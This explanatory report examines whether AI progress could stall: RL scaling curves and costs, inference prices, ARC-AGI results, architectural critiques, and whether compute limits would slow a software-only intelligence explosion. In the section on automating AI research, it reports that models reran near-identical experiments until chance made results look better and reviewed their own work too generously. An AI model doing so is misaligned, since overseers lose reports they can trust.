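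The pessimists were therefore right that pretraining alone had become a less attractive investment, but capabilities as a whole did not level off as they expected. Any delay was short because a second way of using compute was nearly ready when pretraining became expensive.

### Do the reinforcement learning curves flatten?

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) studying how reinforcement learning scales. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems that a program could check. They set aside 1,000 problems, and the model attempted each of these 16 times after every 100 steps of training. Its success rate, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

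R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute used so far, and A is now the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. With the best recipe tested, B was about 2, which means the model has made 90% of its total gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times. Training beyond that point adds very little.

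The curves predicted the rest of a run well. In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and its forecast closely matched the results at 100,000.

However, the ceiling depended on the recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs of the best recipe differed by only about two percentage points. Longer reasoning slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some recipes that looked better early in training ended up worse, so a company that tests ideas only at small scale could choose one that levels off early.

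The formula also assumes that the model and its training problems stay the same. The model trained on the same problems repeatedly, and new ones might have taught it more. The experiments therefore show only that a particular training run will level off, not that reinforcement learning in general will.

It may be hard to see a ceiling in advance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the curve usually flattens late, after far more compute than most training runs use. Until then, a formula with no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, also fits well. On average, the formulas with and without a ceiling each explained more than 99% of the variation. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

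### The price of further scaling

Reinforcement learning could become too expensive to scale up long before more compute stops improving results. In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimated the compute required from charts that OpenAI had published. On a test of competition mathematics, giving o1 100 times as much compute while it answered raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. A later chart covering o1 and o3 was consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% for a 10,000-fold increase.

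Reinforcement learning yields poor returns partly because it gives a model little to learn from. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single score. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

These poor returns mattered little while reinforcement learning took up a small part of the training budget, but the next tenfold increase becomes much more expensive as that part grows:

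| Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pretraining compute | Effect of the next tenfold increase on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord thought the leading companies were approaching the third row, and that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He roughly estimated that matching the improvement from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Further gains would then have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model. This could slow a takeoff by limiting how many AI researchers can run at once. If each one needs 30 times as many tokens, the same chips can run only a thirtieth as many researchers.

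Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but considered the evidence for his figures too thin. He had read the slopes from a few points on charts, and OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the original two charts. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their recipe had more than twice the slope of an older method. If OpenAI doubled the slope of its curve, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times. The experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's training runs, though, so the improvement may not carry over.

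Epoch AI also expected the cost of longer reasoning to fall quickly. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million and cost roughly a third as much. Epoch AI estimated that costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in the cost of using a model would disappear in about one and a half to two years.

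More recent data suggest an even faster fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 13-fold a year, which would cancel a 30-fold increase in about 16 months. In some cases it fell faster. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about four hundredths of a cent per question, or 750 times less.

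These figures describe the cost of matching existing AI abilities. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of running the most advanced models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of a given level of performance fell. A new research skill might therefore be too expensive to use widely at first, then become affordable a year or two later. The delay could be longer in practice, because cheap models may do worse on unfamiliar work than on benchmarks. Epoch AI noted that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle.

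### The record in 2026

The ECI has not levelled off. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's scores, lists GPT-4 at 122 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, an average gain of about 14 points a year. Scores have risen faster since GPT-5, by about 19 points a year, although Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November, so older scores may not be exactly comparable. These gains came after Ord's warning, but they don't show whether he was right about reinforcement learning, because companies were also improving their methods and spending more on compute.

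According to Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling of training compute has added roughly the same number of ECI points over many orders of magnitude. There are few reliable estimates of training compute after 2024, so this relationship has hardly been tested on the newest models. Some efficiency gains may also appear only at large scale, which would make it harder to tell how much compute contributed.

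If the relationship holds, slower growth in compute would delay progress without stopping it. Suppose efficiency keeps tripling every year and each doubling of compute or efficiency still adds 4.5 points. The table shows how long it would then take to gain another 50 points, about the difference between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2.

| Growth in training compute | ECI points gained per year | Time to gain 50 points |
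|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times a year | 17 | 3.0 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 10 | 5.1 years |
| None | 7 | 7.0 years |

A sharp slowdown in compute would therefore add about two years, and a complete halt would add four. The delay would be longer if a shortage of chips also slowed the search for better methods, and shorter if AI sped that search up.

Higher scores may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. It reported that none met the standard it expects of employees. This was a single test at one organisation, and it did not measure change over time. Still, it shows that useful ability could lag behind the index, or even level off while the index continued to rise.

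### What would count as a real plateau?

The clearest sign of a plateau would be a sharp fall in the gains from extra compute. On the past trend, a model trained with ten times as much compute should gain about 15 ECI points, even if methods don't improve. Suppose several companies increased compute that much and gained only two or three points. If harder benchmarks and tests of real work showed similarly small gains, and longer reasoning, new training problems and better training methods didn't help either, the current approach would have reached a plateau.

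Other kinds of slowdown are easier to explain. A benchmark can level off because models have solved nearly all of it, or because some of its official answers are wrong. A single disappointing model may have had a poor training recipe. Scaling laws also predict slower progress when companies increase their compute more slowly. In that case, progress could speed up again as soon as they had more chips.

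A plateau would probably have to last for several generations of models before anyone could tell it from a pause. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released a year after GPT-4, scored only 0.07 units higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, about an eighth of the usual annual gain. The pace then roughly doubled.

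## Could today's AI architecture be a dead end?

The design of the models could also cause a plateau. Nearly all of today's large language models descend from the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Some critics think that fully automated AI research requires an ability that transformers cannot gain from more compute and more of the current training. If they are right, self-improvement would stall until someone found a new design or a new way of learning.

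Nobody can say how long that would take. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can, was a decade away. He thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult.

A missing ability would cause a long delay only if research depended on it and there were no workaround. For example, a model that forgets yesterday's experiment may manage well enough if it can read its own notes.

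### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token use information from the ones before it. The network scores how relevant each earlier token is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information from those tokens. In "Maria thanked Anna because she had helped", the token "she" might take most of its information from "Anna". After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and starts again.

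Developers choose the number of layers in a transformer before training, so it takes the same number of consecutive steps for every token, however hard the problem is. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a circuit of fixed depth can compute anything a transformer of limited numerical precision computes in one pass. Complexity theorists call the class of problems such circuits can solve TC⁰, and they expect that it excludes many tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

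Suppose someone keeps swapping five cups on a table. A person can keep track of the cups' order by watching one swap at a time. If the theorists are right, no transformer can read an arbitrarily long list of swaps and give the final order in a single pass.

Writing out intermediate steps removes much of this limit. The model can write down the order of the cups after each swap and read it back, so each pass handles only one swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal studied a slightly idealised transformer that can write a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the problem. They showed that it can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

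The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and long chains of reasoning take a lot of computation. But fixed depth alone is no longer a reason to think transformers can't do research, so any argument that they are a dead end has to be based on what they learn in practice.

### Learning from a few examples

The computer scientist François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. A system that has practised on millions of similar problems can therefore score well without being very intelligent. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind system that can play 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th if simply given one.

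Chollet designed a test called ARC-AGI to measure this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. For years the results supported him. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then an early version of o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained it on the test's public practice puzzles, so it knew the format, but the puzzles it had to solve were new.

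A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, lasted about a year and a half. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% on it in November 2026, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows.

The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a person. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Learning an unfamiliar game this way was then one of the clearest examples of an ability that scaling had failed to produce.

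The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, released in September, scored 99.9%. In one run, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games, and it acknowledged that this prediction was wrong.

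So today's models can work out unfamiliar rules from very little experience, at least in games with fixed rules and clear goals, but only after an enormous amount of training. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The ARC results don't refute this, because they measure how fast a finished model learns a game and leave out what it took to produce it.

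### Learning on the job

Patel's main worry is continual learning, the ability to keep getting better after training ends. A new employee may be of little use for the first few weeks, then become valuable after months of picking up context and learning from mistakes. But a language model normally starts every task with the same weights. Patel therefore finds it "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs", as quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as people do, according to a summary of *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*.

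Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that AI companies were paying for special training environments to teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would be unnecessary if the companies were close to a system that learned as people do, because it could pick up such skills at work.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further and calls large language models a dead end. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent learns what will happen when it acts and adjusts when it is wrong. A system that could do this would not need a separate training phase. Sutton's criticism fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where models do act and receive feedback, but that training also stops before the model is released.

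The obvious remedy is to keep updating the weights while the model works. Chen, Wang and Qu call this test-time training in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers. The updates typically last one session. Making them permanent is risky because new training can damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Google researchers have tried to limit this damage with Titans, a design in which a separate memory network adjusts its weights as the model reads.

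The other approach leaves the weights alone and stores experience in the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. The newsletter Interconnects, in a reply to Patel, called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". It predicted that better access to a user's information would let models adapt rapidly by about 2027.

How a model's memory is handled can greatly affect its score on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness originally discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game from scratch at every turn. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarized the history instead of deleting the oldest moves, the model's score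 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output.

ARC Prize now reports two scores. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it can use its developer's own memory features. The table combines the foundation's figures with those that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports from its annual results:

| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
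|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so better memory can make up for a great deal. A smaller open model can benefit too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files as they play. They scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 using a single graphics processor, with no training on the test games.

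These games take hours, though, while Patel's employee improves over months. Notes can remind a person how a colleague likes reports written, but they're a poor substitute for practice when a skill is hard to put into words. There is little evidence yet on whether the same is true of AI. Frequent releases may also reduce the problem. OpenAI released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 between early September and mid-November 2026, and a company that trained each version on the previous one's experience would have a slow form of continual learning.

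### Long tasks and models of the world

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued that writing one token at a time makes long work unreliable, because even rare errors add up. If each token had a 0.1% chance of taking the answer off course, only 37% of 1,000-token answers and fewer than 0.01% of 10,000-token answers would stay correct.

Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back to fix it, whereas LeCun's argument assumes that a model can never recover from an error. These models now routinely write far more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem and still reach the right answer, and METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models. LeCun's prediction has therefore failed, although undetected mistakes can still accumulate.

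LeCun's deeper objection is that a model trained on text learns too little about how the world behaves. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that learns to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next and ignores details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. It would then plan by predicting the results of different actions.

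An experiment with taxi routes suggests this worry may be justified. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on turn-by-turn directions from New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but it hadn't learned an accurate map of the city. The street map implied by its answers contained roads that don't exist, and closing 1% of the real streets cut its accuracy to 67%.

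Recent models can keep track of a situation more reliably by writing it down. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make. When ARC Prize let it run code in a game with mazes and guards, it wrote a program to find a path, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened.

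Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this the standard procedure in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against every move so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the original official set-up.

A game with a few exact rules is much easier to represent in a program than a hospital or a living cell, so LeCun may still be right about much of the physical world. That would matter less for self-improvement than for robots, because AI research takes place mainly on computers, where a model with enough compute can run an experiment to find out what happens.

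### Combining known steps in new ways

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks struggle to apply a rule outside the range of their training examples. In one experiment, he trained a network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. When given an odd number, the network still put a 0 at the end. Marcus recommends combining neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules as a calculator does.

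Language models seemed to have a similar weakness. Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 answered only 59% of three-digit multiplications correctly. They concluded that such models solve multi-step problems largely by matching pieces of examples they have seen, and that accuracy collapses when a problem requires longer combinations of those pieces.

Mathematics now provides the best evidence that today's AI architecture is not a dead end. GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about whether loops can cover every connection in a suitable network exactly twice. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. A model cannot retrieve a solution that nobody has found. Most of the steps in a proof may be familiar,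 but mathematicians had been unable to find a combination that works.

Marcus can point out that AI now relies heavily on the symbolic tools he recommended, such as code and proof checkers. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far rules alone could go. Their system, which has no neural network, solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24%, it reached 32%. But general-purpose language models later passed 90%, and they can write symbolic programs themselves, so adding symbols did not require abandoning the transformer.

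Mathematics also has an advantage over much other research, because a proof is either valid or not. Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees the recent results as evidence that AI can exhaustively work through formally stated open problems. ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will look for genuinely new ideas.

### Which abilities are still weak?

By December 2026, transformers had learned unfamiliar games, sustained long chains of reasoning and settled famous open problems, despite predictions that they could not. The strongest evidence that they lack some ability now comes from work where it's hard to tell whether an idea is good.

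AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with a dead end, though even the best model still fell short on most projects.

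Research is a harder test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. They compared the results with a recently published human technique that the models had never seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. After allowing for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, while Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance made their results look better.

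Newer models whose training data probably included the published paper did not match its results either, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. But this was only one problem, and Owen and Bye expected that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton found similar weaknesses when they gave an AI system the research questions behind two new papers, six days, and $3,000 of compute. The papers' authors scored its work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a reprint of a *Nature* report. The system, which used Claude Opus 4.8, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a respectable literature review. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't change course when its method failed, and reviewed its own results too generously.

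These failures look more like poor judgement than something a transformer could never compute, but they may still be hard to fix. Chen and colleagues found that AI improves itself most reliably when a program or proof checker can verify its answers, and less reliably when it has to judge its own answers. If nobody can specify what makes a research direction promising, a new architecture might have the same trouble learning to choose one.

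### Alternatives to the transformer

Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Many proposed replacements try to reduce this computation. State-space models such as Mamba compress the preceding text into a memory of fixed size. But Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that the usual versions have the same difficulty with the cups as transformers, so replacing the transformer doesn't necessarily remove its limits.

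Developers have been combining the transformer's attention mechanism with alternatives. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next used a mechanism that needs less computation in three quarters of its layers and kept attention in the rest. The leading American companies no longer publish such details, so their recent progress may already depend on ideas that the original transformer lacked. If so, the architecture is changing gradually, without the long delay that the dead-end argument predicts.

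Other designs change how a model produces an answer. Inception's Mercury models refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. In October 2026, ARC Prize listed Mercury 3 Preview at 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.17% on ARC-AGI-3, well behind the leaders. But Inception is a much smaller company, so the gap is weak evidence about the design.

Some surprising results come from tiny networks. The Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters and repeatedly applies the same network to its answer. ARC Prize reports that it solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. A network with 76 million parameters reached 36% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. Both are specialised and can't hold a conversation or write software, but they show that a different design can get much more out of a given amount of compute on some problems. They also show that researchers can try a new design without a giant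 data centre.

### Going around the limit

A limit in the architecture delays takeoff only while it blocks research. Research may continue without a solution to the underlying problem if AIs can work around it. For example, an AI with fixed weights might store what it learns in files, and one with an unreliable picture of the world might test a program rather than rely on that picture.

How much this helps depends on who builds the workaround. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general features that every user can switch on but rejects harnesses tailored to the test. This distinction matters for self-improvement because if engineers have to design a new harness for every kind of research, their time becomes the bottleneck. GPT-6 Astra built its own tools for each game, which suggests that this dependence is shrinking. Workarounds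 also have a limit. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that making an agent better at its tasks doesn't necessarily make it better at producing further improvements.

AI might also help to find the next architecture. Small designs take little compute to test, and a system that can prove difficult theorems may be able to work out what a proposed network can compute before anyone trains it. AI could speed up the search without fully automating it. Suppose the missing idea would take ten years to find without AI. If AI made the whole search four times as fast, it would take two and a half years. But if half of the ten years went on large training runs that AI could not shorten, the search would still take more than six years.

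## Can software improve quickly without more computing power?

Large training runs could slow software research, including the search for a new architecture. A company with a fixed number of chips can keep looking for better methods, but it needs those chips both to test the methods and to run its AI researchers.

If AI could nevertheless keep improving its own software on existing chips, a chip shortage would do little to slow a takeoff.

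A shortage of computing power could slow software progress in two ways. AI might come up with ideas faster than the available chips can test them, or the best new methods might work well only in training runs larger than a company can afford. Cleverer researchers might need fewer experiments, but a method that works well only in a larger training run is of little use until someone has the chips for it.

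### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of each input into an amount of output. Most work on this question uses a version with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is the pace of software progress.
- L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
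- K is the compute available for experiments.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

Each quantity is a multiple of its present level, and the two weights of ½ mean that labour and compute matter equally today. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K.

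Suppose compute stays fixed while AI multiplies the amount of research labour. The table shows how many times faster software would improve:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 32 | None | None |

When σ is 0.5, research works like a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. Ten times as much labour cuts the thinking time to a tenth, so the project takes 55% as long and runs 1.8 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the project would run only twice as fast.

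These differences could determine whether a takeoff lasts weeks or years. With a thousand times as much labour, ten years of research at the old pace would take five years if σ is 0.5, about a year if it is 0.83, four months if it is 1, and two weeks if it is 2.

The real gains would probably be smaller, because the formula assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the pace. This isn't guaranteed in research, since teams may duplicate each other's work (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*).

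### What companies' spending reveals

If compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company should buy more compute per researcher. How much more it buys gives an estimate of σ. For instance, if compute per researcher rises by 2% whenever wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this method to 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make labour an excellent substitute for compute.

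They then changed one assumption to reflect the possibility that researchers learn little about the largest models from small experiments. The relevant input becomes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute in its largest training runs. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

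The answers differ because the price of computation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Throughout, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the input is raw compute, that share grew as the input became cheaper, as it would for a substitute. If the input is near-frontier experiments, the share grew as they became more expensive, which suggests companies couldn't do without them.

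The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied it to every company and every year, in effect assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, broadly defined. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

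Most of the checks produced the same split. The estimates for DeepMind alone, for which the wage data are best, were 2.30 and −0.01. However, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements. If the inputs had equal weights, progress could still become about 270 times as fast before reaching a ceiling.

One reason to trust the pessimistic version more is that accounting for the size of training runs reversed the conclusion. If raw compute were the right input, that adjustment should have left the estimate roughly unchanged. But both versions could be wrong, and neither covers a period when AI did much of the research.

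### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Suppose a company's chips can run ten near-frontier experiments a month, and a new method then doubles the efficiency of its software. The company can now run 20 experiments with models as capable as the old ones, or ten larger experiments with models that get the full benefit of the new method. Better software relieves the shortage of computing power if the 20 smaller experiments teach researchers enough, but not if only the ten larger ones are informative.

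Researchers could also get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. In the model that Whitfill and Wu use, being able to rely on experiments a thousandth of the full size has the same effect as being able to run a thousand times as many full-sized ones. AI that improved these predictions would therefore make computing power less of a limit, even without new chips.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and called it mixed. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They accept that experiments that use little computing power may reveal little about very large models, but note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. They think the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence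 explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

### Would a shortage of experiments bite early or late?

Researchers at Epoch AI based their objection to a software-only takeoff on a study of American manufacturing, which estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. They argued that if labour and computing power complement each other this strongly in AI research, the acceleration would die out before software became even ten times as efficient. With equal weights on the two inputs, progress could reach only about five or six times today's pace, however many AI researchers were added.

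Davidson replied in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the pace at roughly 2 to 100 times the present one. He thinks the value for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute would become a serious limit only late in the process.

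One of his reasons is that the economic studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

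Studies that follow industries for longer find that labour and capital replace each other more easily, perhaps because firms have had time to invent ways of working that suit whichever is plentiful. A manufacturer might take years to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Davidson also lists what a company could do with almost unlimited thinking and no new chips. It could design each experiment more carefully, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones, and optimise every piece of code. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a small, low-compute experiment, so manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. For these reasons, Davidson finds a ceiling below ten times the present pace implausible, and even one below 30 times somewhat implausible. The company also needs only one route to better AI that takes little compute.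 If large experiments became a bottleneck, it could work on better tools for existing models or on methods that it can test in small experiments.

Davidson's historical argument is less secure. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. But a commenter on the LessWrong post of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* pointed out that individual companies may still have been able to run as many of these experiments. A company that raises its budget for each model from $1 million to $100 million can raise its budget for experiments just as much. Davidson thought the leading companies' training runs had grown faster than their total compute, but he wasn't confident.

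Another commenter argued against a low ceiling. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while the labour devoted to leading AI research had grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become so scarce that extra compute was nearly worthless, but companies kept buying more compute. Davidson found this convincing for raw compute, but less so if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less.

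Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Limited compute could still delay progress noticeably well before such growth ended. In the table above, elasticities of 0.83 and 1 give similar results when labour rises tenfold, but when it rises a thousandfold, progress is only a third as fast at 0.83 as at 1.

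### A formula without a ceiling

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a simpler production function:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here the elasticity of substitution is 1, so extra labour always helps. Ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it 45 times as fast. If a company divides a fixed stock of chips between AI researchers and experiments, the best split is 55% for researchers and 45% for experiments.

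The exponents are informed guesses. Greenblatt has also used 0.6 and 0.4, based partly on asking people how much research would slow down if researchers had a tenth as much compute. With an exponent of 0.4, research would be about 2.5 times slower, and with 0.45, about 2.8 times slower.

The formula shows why a large gain in one kind of work can have only a modest effect on progress. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, experiments still need compute, and better algorithms are only one source of AI progress.

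Under this formula, self-sustaining acceleration is also harder to reach. When AI research labour rises by 1%, total research effort rises by only 0.55%, so the return to research would have to be above 1.8 instead of 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and most of these estimates are below that threshold. The threshold would drop back towards 1 if each efficiency gain also reduced the computing power needed for experiments without making them less informative.

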